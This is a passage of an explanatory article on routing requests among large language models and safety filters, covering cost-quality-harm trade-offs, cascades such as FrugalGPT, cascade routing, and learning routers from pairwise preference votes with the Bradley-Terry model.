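# Choosing an AI model or safeguard for each request, and learning the choice from preference data

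## What does it mean to choose a model or a safeguard for each request?

Model routing means deciding which of several models should answer each request to an AI service. The models are mostly large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and write replies to users. They differ in what they do well and in what they cost to run. Operators can also decide whether to check each request, or its answer, with one safety filter, several or none. A check that makes sense for a question about drug doses may only get in the way of one about spelling.

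Models differ greatly in price. Companies that sell access to them charge by the token, a fragment of text roughly the length of a short word. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses a hypothetical price list typical of September 2026, in which a million tokens of output cost $30 from the most capable tier of models, 25 times the $1.20 charged for the smallest. The extra money is wasted whenever the small model would have answered just as well, but most services still send every request to one model that the operator picked in advance.

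### The decision and its vocabulary

Suppose a service has a cheap model, an expensive model and two safety filters, one that looks for requests about weapons and one that looks for signs of a user in distress. For each request, the service must choose which model will answer it and which filters, if any, will check it. With two models and each filter either on or off, there are eight possible combinations.

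A *request* is one input to the service, which may be a prompt, a conversation so far, or the current state of a task that an agent (a model that acts through software tools) is working on. The *pool* is the set of models or safeguards on offer. A *router* is a program that reads the request and picks from the pool before any model answers. A *cascade* runs a cheaper model or filter first, then a more expensive one only if the first result looks inadequate. A *safeguard* is anything an operator applies to a request or an answer to prevent harm. Examples include safety instructions, refusals, questions to a human, and filters, many of which are guard models trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

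Choosing safeguards differs from choosing a model because a request may need several safeguards or none. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a router that passes each conversation to one or more specialised filters, or to none if the conversation looks harmless.

To judge whether a router is worth having, an operator can compare it with the *best fixed model*, the single model that does best on average if it receives every request. The operator has to identify that model from past data, and the model chosen this way is the *deployable baseline*. *Routeability Before Routing* (Lu, Kjorvezir and colleagues, 2026) follows this practice, picking the model on one part of its data and scoring it on another. Picking the model on the test data instead gives a *hindsight baseline*, which scores at least as well on those data but which no operator could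 have known beforehand. The *per-request oracle* is an imaginary router that always picks the model whose recorded result was best. The gap between the best fixed model and the oracle is the most that any router could gain.

### Value, price and expected harm

The basic rule is to choose, for each request, the option with the highest

expected value of the answer − price − expected harm.

"Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by probability, because nobody knows whether an answer will be good before it exists. The value of an answer may be its chance of being correct multiplied by what a correct answer is worth, or it may come from pairwise preferences, which are records of which of two answers people liked better. The price covers the charge for the model and any filter, and an operator can add a charge for the user's waiting time. Expected harm is the probability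 of a harmful result multiplied by how bad it would be. A safeguard lowers expected harm, but it adds to the price, and it also lowers expected value whenever it blocks an answer that was fine.

An invented example shows how the rule works, ignoring harm at first. A successful answer is worth 100 cents to the operator. The strong model costs 10 cents a request and the weak model 1 cent. Three requests come in, and the router has each model's probability of success on each one.

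| Invented request | Strong model succeeds | Weak model succeeds | Net value, strong (cents) | Net value, weak (cents) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformat a list of dates | 0.95 | 0.94 | 85 | 93 | weak |
| Find a fault in a program | 0.90 | 0.50 | 80 | 49 | strong |
| Interpret a vague contract clause | 0.60 | 0.55 | 50 | 54 | weak |

Routing yields an expected 93 + 80 + 54 = 227 cents. Using the strong model for every request yields 215 cents and using the weak model for every request yields 196, so routing beats the better fixed choice by 12 cents. The strong model is more likely to succeed on every request, but it costs 9 cents more, so it is worth using only where it raises the chance of success by more than 9 percentage points. It does that on only one request. The contract clause is the request the strong model is most likely to fail, yet it goes to the weak model because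 the strong model raises the chance of success by only 5 points. The choice depends on how much the strong model adds, which can be little even when a request is hard.

The same calculation can include safeguards. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a harmful answer costs 500 cents and that either model has a 2% chance of giving one to the contract question. This lowers the weak model's net value by 10 cents, from 54 to 44. A filter that costs half a cent, catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly blocks 3% of good ones raises the net value to about 51 cents. For the list of dates, where the chance of harm might be one in ten thousand, the same filter would lose the operator about 3 cents, nearly all of it from blocking good answers.

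Operators often have a budget and no settled figure for what a success is worth. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, treat this case. They maximise expected quality subject to a limit B on average cost, and prove that the best strategy gives each request the model i with the highest

q̂ᵢ(x) − λĉᵢ(x),

where q̂ᵢ(x) is the estimated quality of that model's answer to request x, ĉᵢ(x) is its estimated cost, and λ is a number that converts cost into quality. The budget determines λ. Give the operator in the invented example 21 cents for the three requests. Using the weak model everywhere takes 3 cents and each upgrade to the strong model takes 9 more, so there is money for two upgrades. They should go where 9 cents buy the most success, which is the program (40 points) and then the contract (5 points), ahead of the dates (1 point). Any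 λ between 1/9 and 5/9 of a percentage point per cent spent produces exactly this allocation. Cut the budget to 12 cents and only the program gets the strong model, which corresponds to a λ above 5/9. A budget is therefore a price in disguise. The one complication is ties: where two models come out equal, the optimal strategy may have to pick between them at random, in a proportion that spends exactly the budget.

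All of this assumes the probabilities are known. Dekoninck and colleagues stress that a router that relies on inaccurate quality estimates will fail even in applications suited to routing. They also found that costs were much easier to estimate than quality.

### Other ways to use several models

A service could also use an *ensemble*, which runs every model on every request and either keeps the best answer or combines the answers. According to *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026), one example, LLM-Blender, compares the candidate answers in pairs, ranks them and merges the best into a new one. The service has to pay for every model in the ensemble. It also needs a way to judge finished answers, whereas a router must predict how good an answer will be. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between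 its router and a reward model, a program that scores finished answers.

Judging finished answers is valuable if it is done well. We can estimate its value from the invented figures if we ignore harm and assume that the two models succeed or fail independently and that a free, faultless judge recognises a good answer. Running both models on all three requests would then net about 244 cents, compared with the router's 227. A cascade with the same judge, which calls the strong model only when the weak one has failed, would net about 264, and the per-request oracle about 267. Real judges make mistakes and cost money, and two models may well fail on the same questions, so the real advantage would be smaller and could vanish. A router needs no judge and makes the user wait for only one model. The router in the example has exactly the right probabilities and could not do better with them. The oracle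 nets 40 cents more because it knows how each attempt turned out.

"Routing" can also mean choosing among the parts of a single model. A *mixture-of-experts* model contains many sub-networks and activates only a few of them for each token. Elbakoury and colleagues distinguish this from routing between models. Developers train the internal routing together with the rest of the model, and an application that calls the model never sees it. Routing between models happens outside them, and the models often come from different companies with their own prices. A router also differs from a load balancer, which spreads traffic over interchangeable copies of one program so that none of them is overloaded.

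### Harm as a limit

A penalty works well for controlling spending and less well for controlling harm. To set a penalty for harm, an operator has to say how many useful answers make up for one that helps somebody get hurt, and many would refuse to give a number. Even a penalty that sounds severe can be too small to enforce a standard. Elbakoury and colleagues give an example about answer quality that applies directly to harm. An operator wants a quality of at least 0.950 and charges a penalty of 2 dollars per unit of missing quality. The expensive model meets the standard and costs 1.5 cents a request, while the cheap one scores 0.949 and costs 0.06 cents. The cheap model's penalty is only 0.2 cents, which brings its total to 0.26 cents, so it is chosen even though it misses the standard.

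Alternatively, the operator can treat harm as a constraint, fixing the most that is acceptable and then looking for the best value within that limit. *MultiRisk* (2025) takes this approach, maximising the helpfulness of answers under separate limits on two measures of harmfulness and one of uncertainty. *Risk-Controlled Post-Processing of Decision Policies* (2026) caps the share of wrong answers when routing multiple-choice exam questions between a small, fast model and one that uses more computation and reasons at length before answering. In the experiment, the method met every cap and used 12–19% less computation than choosing between the models at random with the same error rate, a rather undemanding comparison.

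The two approaches are closely related mathematically. *Steering Frozen LLMs* (2026) sets a minimum level of expected safety for each request and points out that, under standard conditions, some weight on safety would lead to the same choice. This is the budget argument again, with harm in place of money. The approaches differ in practice when circumstances change. If the safer model doubles in price, an operator who uses a fixed weight on safety will accept more harm, while one who has set a minimum level of safety will pay more.

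A limit on average harm can still allow disastrous results for one kind of request. Elbakoury and colleagues imagine a cheap model that is right on 99% of requests but wrong on the other 1%, which are all questions about one kind of interaction between medicines. Sending every request to that model would meet a 99% target. They propose setting a separate minimum quality for each group of requests that the operator has reason to protect, such as those in one language or on one subject. Someone must then define the groups and measure quality within each, and a group's average can still mask bad answers. If certain requests must go to a particular model, Elbakoury and colleagues recommend making that an explicit rule.

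### Origins in selection, rejection and deferral

The problem is older than language models. Rice's *The Algorithm Selection Problem* (1975 technical report, published 1976) gave the classical formulation, in which the task is to build a selector that maps each problem in a set to the algorithm that will do best on it, given a set of algorithms and a measure of performance. According to *Automated Algorithm Selection* (Kerschke, Hoos and colleagues, 2018), practical methods took decades to arrive, but then brought large gains on hard combinatorial problems such as satisfiability (deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true). Good selectors closed between 25% and 96% of the gap between the best fixed algorithm and an oracle that always picks the best algorithm for each problem.

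That literature already had counterparts to the ensemble and the cascade. A *parallel portfolio* runs all the algorithms at once, and a *schedule* runs them one after another, each for a limited time. For a satisfiability problem, the portfolio can stop when one algorithm has solved it. Systems built on language models use a judge because an answer in ordinary prose doesn't show whether the problem has been solved.

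Lu and colleagues regard LLM routing as a form of Rice's problem but consider the analogy incomplete. A router for language models must work from the meaning of a prompt. The scores are often so coarse that many models tie for best, and whether routing helps can depend heavily on which models are in the pool. The success of selectors on logical formulas is therefore weak evidence of how well a router will work on prompts.

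A separate line of work began with machines that read printed characters and could decline to read one. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest overall risk. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the now-standard cost-based model of rejection. If the penalty is 1 for an error and c for a rejection, the machine should reject any case where its probability of error exceeds c.

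Rejection in this form does not specify what happens to the case afterwards. In *learning to defer*, the case goes to an expert, who may also be wrong. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) notes that some earlier methods trained the classifier without regard to the expert and then relied on whichever of the two seemed more certain. Other methods train the classifier and the deferral rule together, so that the classifier can concentrate on cases where the expert is weak. An operator who buys finished models cannot train them this way and can only learn the rule for choosing among them. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) studies this situation for a cascade of two models and shows that Chow's rule is the special case of deferral in which the second model is always right.

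A human expert can be added to the invented example as another option and compared with the models in the same way. Suppose a lawyer always succeeds and costs 30 cents a request, for a net value of 70 cents. The dates and the program should stay with the models, which net 93 and 80 cents. The contract clause should go to the lawyer, because the better model nets only 54 cents on it.

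## How does a router predict which model will do well, and when should it try a cheap model first?

To apply the rule of value minus price minus harm, a router needs an estimate of how well each model would answer the request. Most routers estimate this from records of how the same models did on earlier requests. A cascade also uses the cheap model's answer, but it pays for that answer on every request.

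### Predicting quality from past results

To build a predictive router, an operator collects a training set of requests and runs every model in the pool on all of them. A grader scores each answer, for example 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. An *embedding model* then converts each request into a vector (a list of numbers), so that requests with similar meanings have nearby vectors. For each model in the pool, the operator fits a predictor that estimates the model's score from a request's vector. When a new request arrives, the router computes its vector, predicts each model's score, subtracts λ times that model's price and picks the model with the highest result.

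The simplest predictor, used by a *nearest-neighbour* router, finds the k training requests whose vectors are closest to the new request's and averages each model's scores on them. In the earlier invented example, the request is to find a fault in a program. If k is 10, and the strong model solved nine of the ten most similar training requests while the weak model solved five, the router estimates their chances of success at 0.9 and 0.5, as that example assumed, and picks the strong model.

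Ten neighbours are too few to rely on, though. A model that solves five requests out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere between about 20% and 80%, and in this example the right choice depends on whether the strong model adds more than 9 percentage points. Averaging over several hundred neighbours would reduce the random error, but the more distant ones may have little in common with the new request.

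A linear predictor draws on the whole training set. Jitkrittum, Narasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference*, write it as

γ̂ₘ(x) = wₘ · Φ(x),

where Φ(x) is the vector of request x, wₘ is a list of weights for model m and γ̂ₘ(x) is the model's predicted error. The operator chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the recorded errors, and the router picks the model with the lowest γ̂ₘ(x) + λcₘ, where cₘ is its cost. Researchers have tried many more elaborate predictors. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a large benchmark called LLMRouterBench showed that several of them did not consistently beat simple baselines.

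All of this requires a score for every answer. When there is no correct answer to check against, a router can instead learn from people's comparisons of answers, as Ong and colleagues' router does.

### A trained classifier for two models

With only two models, a router can predict directly whether the cheaper one is good enough. Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid LLM*, trained a small language model of the kind that outputs a score and no text. It reads the request once, and they treat its cost as negligible. The score estimates

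Pr[q(S(x)) ≥ q(L(x))],

the probability that the small model's answer S(x) will be at least as good as the large model's answer L(x), where q measures quality. A request therefore counts as easy whenever the small model can match the large one, even if both answer it badly.

Ding and colleagues labeled the training requests by running both models and comparing their answers by BART score, an automatic measure of text quality. A single comparison is a noisy label because language models can answer the same request differently each time. The researchers therefore drew ten answers from each model and labeled each request with the proportion of comparisons in which the small model did at least as well.

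These labels are of little use when the large model is far better than the small one. When Ding and colleagues paired Flan-T5, with 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the proportion was zero for almost 90% of requests. Routers trained on such labels did little better than assigning requests at random. Ding and colleagues therefore counted a request as easy if the small model's answer was worse by no more than a chosen margin. This gives the router more varied labels to learn from, but it also trains the router to accept some loss of quality.

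The operator sets a threshold on the score and can change it later without retraining. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 as the small model and GPT-3.5-turbo as the large one, sending 22% of requests to the small model lowered the BART score by about 1%. Ding and colleagues also report up to 40% fewer calls to the large model with no loss of quality, but that depends on the pair. According to Elbakoury and colleagues' summary, sending 40% of requests to the small model did not reduce quality when the pair was the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, but reduced it by 2.9% when the large model was GPT-3.5-turbo. These percentages are shares of calls, not savings. If running costs were proportional to model size, sending 40% of requests to the smaller Llama would cut the bill by only about 18%.

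### Adding a model the router was not trained on

The predictors described so far work only for models in the training table. Operators add and retire models often, and running each new one on the whole training set and refitting the router can be expensive. Jitkrittum and colleagues found a way to add a model with one short test.

The method first sorts a large set of training requests into groups with similar vectors, which requires no correct answers. It then runs the new model on a much smaller set of requests with known answers and records the model's error rate in each group. The router needs only these error rates and the model's price. When a request arrives, the router finds its group and picks the model with the lowest sum of error rate in that group and λ times the price. Suppose a new model gets 4 out of 50 translation requests wrong and 20 out of 50 programming requests. Its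 error rates are 8% and 40%, so the router could start using it for translation the same day and leave programming to other models.

The method's weakness is that it treats all requests in a group alike. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove a limit on the extra errors this causes compared with an ideal router. For any request, each model has a gap between its chance of getting that request wrong and its error rate for the request's group. The extra errors cannot exceed the average, across requests, of the largest such gap. Smaller groups should narrow the gaps, but they also leave fewer test requests for measuring each group's error rates. With a single group, the router makes the same choice for every request.

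One experiment trained a router on two thirds of the 112 models in EmbedLLM, a collection of model answers, and made it choose among the rest. It did almost as well as a router trained on all 112. Nearest-neighbour prediction did surprisingly badly, largely because its only results for the new models came from the test set, a tenth of all the requests.

Jitkrittum and colleagues also tested routers under *distribution shift*, where the requests a system receives differ from those it was tuned on. They built the routers from Chatbot Arena, where people compare models in open conversation, and tested them on the benchmark questions in EmbedLLM. They scored each router by the area under its curve of accuracy against cost. Nearest-neighbour prediction scored 0.472, worse than the 0.507 for a baseline that does not use the request. Grouping requests by their embeddings scored 0.529. The best result,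 0.545, came from describing each request by seven attributes related to its difficulty. Only this method matched the accuracy of the best single model, at 97% of that model's cost.

### Letting the cheap model answer first

*FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) presented an influential early cascade for language models. In March 2023, reading a million tokens cost 20 cents with GPT-J, a small open model, and 30 dollars with GPT-4. The system sends a request to up to three models in turn. After each answer, a small scoring model reads the request and the answer and estimates the answer's reliability on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is above a threshold, the user gets that answer. Otherwise, the request goes to the next model. Chen and colleagues trained the scorer on answers marked right or wrong, then searched for the list of models and the thresholds that gave the highest accuracy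 within a budget.

In their main case study, the task was to classify financial headlines by whether they meant the price of gold was going up, going down, staying level, or none of these. The search produced a cascade that accepts GPT-J's answer if it scores above 0.96, then accepts J1-Large's answer if it scores above 0.37, and otherwise calls GPT-4. This cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. A cascade can be more accurate than its most expensive model because models make different mistakes. On about 6% of the headlines, GPT-4 was wrong and a given cheap model was right.

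The same paper's better-known claim is that the cascade can match the accuracy of the best single model while cutting costs by up to 98%. Neither figure is a good guide to what a general assistant would save, because an answer with four possible values is easy to score, and Chen and colleagues trained and tested the cascade on headlines from the same collection.

*AutoMix* (2023) has the small model check its own answer instead of using a specially trained scorer. A second prompt gives the model the source text, the question and the answer, and asks whether the answer is valid given the text. Earlier work had found such self-checks unreliable for correcting mistakes, but *AutoMix* found them useful for deciding when to call a larger model. Its router treats the check as a noisy measurement of the answer's hidden quality, and can be trained on as few as 50 examples. The check needs a source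 text to compare the answer with, which many requests lack.

A cascade can also use the probability that the model assigned to its answer. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens, so a long answer looks doubtful merely because it is long. According to *RouteLMT* (2026), Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this bias in 2024 and got better results from a learned rule that uses the uncertainty of individual tokens.

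### What each arrangement costs

Suppose that 30% of requests need a strong model, which costs 10 units per request, and that a weak model costing 1 unit can handle the rest. A router that makes no mistakes spends an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 units per request. A cascade that makes no mistakes spends 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.0 units, because it runs the weak model on every request and discards its answer for 30% of them.

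A cascade can make up for this by deciding more accurately, since it decides after the cheap model has answered and a router decides before. Suppose 30 of every 100 requests are hard, and both methods send 27 of those to the strong model. To reach that number, the router also sends 20 of the 70 easy requests to the strong model, while the cascade sends only 5.

| Invented case | Hard requests sent to strong model (of 30) | Easy requests sent to strong model (of 70) | Cost per request |
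|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect router | 30 | 0 | 3.7 |
| Perfect cascade | 30 | 0 | 4.0 |
| Imperfect router | 27 | 20 | 5.2 |
| Imperfect cascade | 27 | 5 | 4.2 |
| Strong model for everything | 30 | 70 | 10.0 |

More generally, let the weak model cost w and the strong one s. If a router sends a share r of requests to the strong model and a cascade sends a share e, the router costs w + (s − w)r and the cascade costs w + se. The cascade is cheaper when

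e < (1 − w/s)r.

At the prices in the example, the cascade costs less than the router only if it sends fewer than nine tenths as many requests to the strong model as the router does. If the weak model cost half as much as the strong one, the cascade would have to send fewer than half as many. When more than 90% of requests need the strong model, even a perfect cascade at the example's prices costs more than using the strong model for everything. The formula leaves out the cost of the judge and the delay for users who must wait for two answers.

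Both arrangements get a complete answer from the strong model whenever they call it. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) describes this as a basic limitation of routing, since some requests might need only partial help from the strong model.

### An optimal rule for routing and cascading together

A router cannot switch models after a bad answer, and a cascade has to start with the cheap model even when that model will almost certainly fail. Dekoninck and colleagues remove both restrictions with *cascade routing*, which can start with any model and then, based on the answer, either stop or run any other model.

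The method treats every set of models as one option. With two models the options are the weak one, the strong one, or both. The cost of a set is the sum of its members' costs, and its quality is the expected quality of the best answer in it. At step j the router updates its estimates using the answers it already has and considers every set M that contains the models it has already run. It then picks the set with the highest

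q̂_M(x) − λⱼĉ_M(x).

If the router has already tried every model in that set, it stops. Otherwise, it runs the cheapest untried model in the set.

Dekoninck and colleagues give an example with two models that cost 0.5 and 1 and have predicted qualities of 0.5 and 0.8. With λ at 0.1, and ignoring uncertainty, the weak model is worth 0.45, the strong one 0.70 and both together 0.65, so the router runs the strong model first. If the strong model's answer lowers its estimated quality to 0.1, stopping is worth 0 and adding the weak model is worth 0.35. The router therefore tries the weak model next, whereas an ordinary cascade never moves from an expensive model to a cheaper one.

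The number of possible sets doubles with each model added to the pool and passes 2,000 with eleven models. Dekoninck and colleagues show that the router can ignore most of them. The more answers it already has, the less another one adds, so if adding a model lowers a set's value, the router can discard the resulting set and every larger set that contains it.

They also work out when a simple threshold like the ones in *FrugalGPT* is just as good. Each model must cost the same on every request, the models not yet run must have the same expected quality on every request, and the quality of the whole chain must equal that of the last model run. The second condition is particularly unrealistic. Because of it, a threshold cascade will pass a request up to the strong model even when that model has no real chance of answering it.

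The proof of optimality treats the estimates at each step as fixed and ignores what the next answer might reveal. A strategy that planned ahead might do better, because it could run a cheap model partly to learn how hard the request is. The method also assumes that a service holding several answers can tell which is best.

Dekoninck and colleagues measured the gains as the area under the quality-cost curve, in percent. On RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from eleven models, they simulated predictors of different accuracy by adding random noise to the true scores, and they halved the noise once a model had answered. On other tasks they used estimators that an operator could build, except on SWE-Bench, a set of real software faults to repair, where they judged each finished repair with the benchmark's own tests.

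| Strategy | RouterBench, low noise | RouterBench, high noise | SWE-Bench, ten systems | Maths and code | Classification, Gemma models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without reading the request | 70.5 | 70.5 | 40.5 | 45.2 | 61.7 |
| Routing | 83.3 | 72.7 | 40.5 | 58.2 | 64.4 |
| Cascade with thresholds | 84.5 | 69.8 | 38.5 | 47.0 | 54.3 |
| Cascade routing | 87.2 | 74.4 | 54.1 | 58.2 | 64.8 |

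The largest gain, nearly 14 points, is on SWE-Bench. The length of a fault report and the project it came from barely helped the router predict which system would succeed, so routing did no better than mixing systems at random. The threshold cascade did worse still, even though the tests judged its answers perfectly. The tests only pass or fail, so a threshold either accepts every answer or keeps running more systems until one succeeds, including on faults that none can fix. Cascade routing can stop trying on those faults. Dekoninck and colleagues defend using the tests because writing a test that reproduces a fault is often easier than repairing it. But an operator's own tests would be less complete than the benchmark's, so the gain would probably be smaller.

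The opposite is true for maths and code. Dekoninck and colleagues gave the predictor the name of the benchmark each question came from, which indicated whether to prefer a maths model or a coding model. Looking at the answers added nothing to the gain from plain routing.

### Why poor estimates undo the gain

A router picks the model with the highest estimate, which is often too high. The more models in the pool, the more likely the router is to overrate one. A cascade has the further problem of depending on its judge. If the judge's scores were pure noise, the cascade in the invented example would escalate 30 requests in every hundred at a cost of 4.0 units each and catch only 9 of the 30 hard ones. Sending 30 random requests straight to the strong model would do equally well for 3.7 units.

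Something similar happened in the classification test with Gemma models, where the estimates came mainly from the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. The threshold cascade scored 7 points below the random mixture. Cascade routing beat the best alternative there and on the other tasks with poor estimates, but never by much more than one point. Dekoninck and colleagues conclude that, even when the models differ greatly in size, a cascade is worthwhile only if judging an answer is considerably more informative than predicting its quality in advance.

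In the more recent *OrcaRouter*, Bao, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a commercial router built by their own company. It represents each request by 384 numbers from an embedding model and 40 hand-made features, such as length and signs of the type of task, and has one linear predictor for each of ten models. They tested it on RouterArena, a public benchmark of 8,400 requests that combines accuracy and cost in one score. The router scored 72.08, compared with 70.31 for the best fixed model and 80.72 for the per-request oracle, so it closed about 17% of the gap. It answered 75.5% of requests correctly at a cost of $1 per thousand requests, while the best fixed model answered 70.3% correctly at 10 cents per thousand. Each extra correct answer therefore cost about 1.7 cents, which is more likely to be worth paying for legal advice than for sorting headlines.

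More training data would probably not have helped much. When Bao and colleagues fitted the predictors to the test requests themselves, which no operator could do, the score rose only to 74.05. The remaining gap to the oracle must come from information that a linear predictor cannot extract from these features, and from the oracle knowing how every attempt turned out.

Rewording a request also changed the router's choice of model 16.7% of the time, because the leading models' predicted scores were often almost equal. When the top two scores were close, Bao and colleagues tried picking whichever of the two models had done better on average in training. This reduced the rate of changes to 2.4% but lowered the router's score by 0.86 points, nearly half of its lead over the best fixed model.

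## How is a router learned from pairwise preferences?

The predictors described so far learn from scores, but many requests have none. A letter of condolence, for example, has no answer key. Most people who read two such letters can still say which they prefer, and a large collection of these judgements can train a router.

Comparisons are enough because the choice between two models depends only on how much better one is than the other, as with the contract clause in the invented example. The router in *Meta-Router* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore predicts only the gain in quality from using the expensive model, and picks that model when the gain outweighs its extra cost.

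We can estimate the gain from votes. Suppose that users vote for the right answer when only one of the two is right, and call a tie otherwise. The strong model finds the fault in the program 90% of the time and the weak one 50%. If they succeed independently, the strong model wins 45% of the votes and loses 5%. This 40-point gap equals the difference between their success rates. Real votes also reflect people's tastes and mistakes, so they measure the gain less accurately.

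Votes also take much less work to collect than grades. Zhang and colleagues point out that grading open-ended answers in a field such as medicine takes experts, detailed scoring rules and careful reading, and that HealthBench, a carefully graded set of health conversations, has only 5,000 examples. On the website Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one or declares a tie. Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* that visitors had cast millions of votes by early 2025.

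### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn votes into predictions is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each language model i a score βᵢ, and takes the probability that people prefer i's answer to j's to be

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)).

This is the logistic function of the difference βᵢ − βⱼ. It equals 50% when the scores are the same and approaches 100% as the difference grows. Ong and colleagues print the exponent with the opposite sign, which would make a higher score mean a weaker model. *AutoEval Done Right* (2024) traces this statistical model to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. The World Chess Federation and the European Go Federation use it to rank players.

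Suppose model A has a score of 1.79, B has 1.10 and C has 0. A leads B by 0.69, which gives it a 67% chance of winning, or odds of 2 to 1. B leads C by 1.10, which gives it a 75% chance, or odds of 3 to 1. A's lead over C is the sum of these leads, 1.79, so its odds are the product, 6 to 1, and its chance of winning is 86%. The scores give this last prediction even if nobody has compared A with C. However, they cannot represent inconsistent preferences, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A.

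An analyst fits the scores by finding the values that make the recorded votes most probable. If A wins 60 of 100 votes against B and no other models are involved, the best estimate of A's lead is the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. With many models, a standard logistic regression finds all the scores at once. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains that Chatbot Arena then rescales the scores to resemble chess Elo ratings. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, so a 25-point lead means winning about 54% of the votes that aren't ties.

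If each model had a single score, a router would send every request to the model with the highest one, so the scores have to vary with the request. An operator could fit a separate leaderboard for each kind of request, but rare kinds would get too few votes. Frick and colleagues give the example of SQL, a language for querying databases, which accounts for 0.6% of requests on Chatbot Arena. A stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes on SQL requests, so the operator would have to collect around a million votes in all.

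### Turning sparse votes into training data

In *RouteLLM*, Ong and colleagues tried to predict from a request alone whether a strong model's answer would beat a weak model's. They started with 80,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, held back 5,000 for validation and dropped requests shorter than 16 characters. This left about 65,000 comparisons among 64 models. The conversations were in more than 100 languages, but 81% were in English.

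Sixty-four models make 2,016 possible pairs, so the average pair had about 32 votes, well under 0.1% of the total. Those votes were spread over requests as different as poems, programs and travel plans, so an operator choosing between two particular models could learn almost nothing from them.

Ong and colleagues sorted the models into ten tiers by leaderboard score, placing the boundaries so that scores within each tier differed as little as possible. The top two tiers became the strong class, with seven models including several versions of GPT-4. The third tier became the weak class, with 17 models including Mixtral 8x7B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. A vote between any strong model and any weak one counts as a vote between the classes, which pools 119 pairs into one. The training data include the request and the winner but not the answers. Because of the pooling, the router treats all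 the models in a class as interchangeable and cannot learn, for example, that one of them is unusually good at translation.

Even the pooled votes were sparse, so Ong and colleagues tried adding labels from two other sources. The first was about 1,500 questions from the validation set of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They labeled the winner by checking which model had chosen the correct option. The second was GPT-4 acting as a judge. A collection called Nectar already held GPT-4's answers to a wide range of requests, so they ran Mixtral on the same requests and asked GPT-4 which answer was better, taking precautions against known biases of such judges. This produced about 120,000 labels for around $700. Some routers rely on labels of this kind alone, and Moslem and Kelleher give Arch-Router as an example.

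### Four ways to predict the winner

Ong and colleagues compared four predictors, from one that needs no training to one with 8 billion parameters.

*Similarity-weighted ranking* fits a new, small Bradley-Terry model for each request. It compares the request's vector with those of all the training requests and gives each past vote a weight of 10^(1 + S), where S measures the similarity. A vote on a nearly identical request, with S close to 1, gets a weight of about 100, and a vote on an unrelated one, with S near 0, gets about 10. With only two scores to fit, one for each class, and no ties, the strong class's predicted win probability is its weighted share of the votes. Because the weights differ by a factor of only about ten, thousands of loosely related votes can outweigh a few close matches.

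*Matrix factorisation* comes from recommendation systems, which use it to predict which films a customer will like. The method learns a short vector for each model and a way of converting a request's vector to the same number of entries. It multiplies the two vectors element by element and takes a learned weighted sum of the products, which gives a score δ(M, q) for model M on request q. The probability that one model beats another is the logistic function of the first model's score minus the second's, as in Bradley-Terry.

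An invented example with two-element vectors shows how this separates requests. The strong model has the vector (2.0, 1.0), the weak model has (0.5, 0.9), and all the weights are 1. A programming request might become (1, 0), which gives the strong model a lead of 1.5 and an 82% chance of winning. A request for small talk might become (0, 1), which gives the strong model a lead of 0.1 and a 52% chance. In practice the vectors are longer, and nobody assigns a meaning to their elements.

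The third predictor is a classifier like Ding and colleagues', built on BERT, a fairly small language model. Ong and colleagues adjusted all of BERT's parameters during training. The fourth is Llama 3 8B, which is large enough to write answers itself. Ong and colleagues added a new token to its vocabulary for each possible outcome of a comparison and trained it to output the right one for a given request. The prediction is the probability it assigns to the token for a win by the stronger model.

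Whichever predictor the operator uses, the router picks the strong model if that model's predicted win probability is at least a threshold α, and the weak model otherwise. Raising α saves money because fewer requests go to the strong model. To send 30% of requests to the strong model, the operator can run the predictor on a sample of past requests and choose α so that 30% of them have a win probability of at least α.

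### How Ong and colleagues measured success

A router that always picks the strong model gets the best answers and saves nothing, so a quality score on its own says little. Ong and colleagues use the *performance gap recovered*,

PGR = (r(router) − r(weak)) / (r(strong) − r(weak)),

where r is the average quality of the answers. If the weak model scores 60, the strong one 90 and the router 75, the router has recovered half of the gap.

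The *average performance gap recovered* (APGR) is the average PGR over ten settings of the threshold, which send 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of requests to the strong model. The *call-performance threshold* is the smallest share of requests that the router must send to the strong model to recover a given part of the gap. Sending a random 30% of requests to the strong model recovers 30% of the gap, and the same holds for other shares. Random routing therefore has an APGR of about 0.5, and a router is useful only if it scores higher.

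Recovering half of the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 is a small gain on MT Bench, a set of 160 open-ended questions. A router that does so scores 8.8, which is 95% of GPT-4's 9.3, but these figures imply that Mixtral alone scores about 8.3, or 89%.

### What the votes taught, and what the added labels changed

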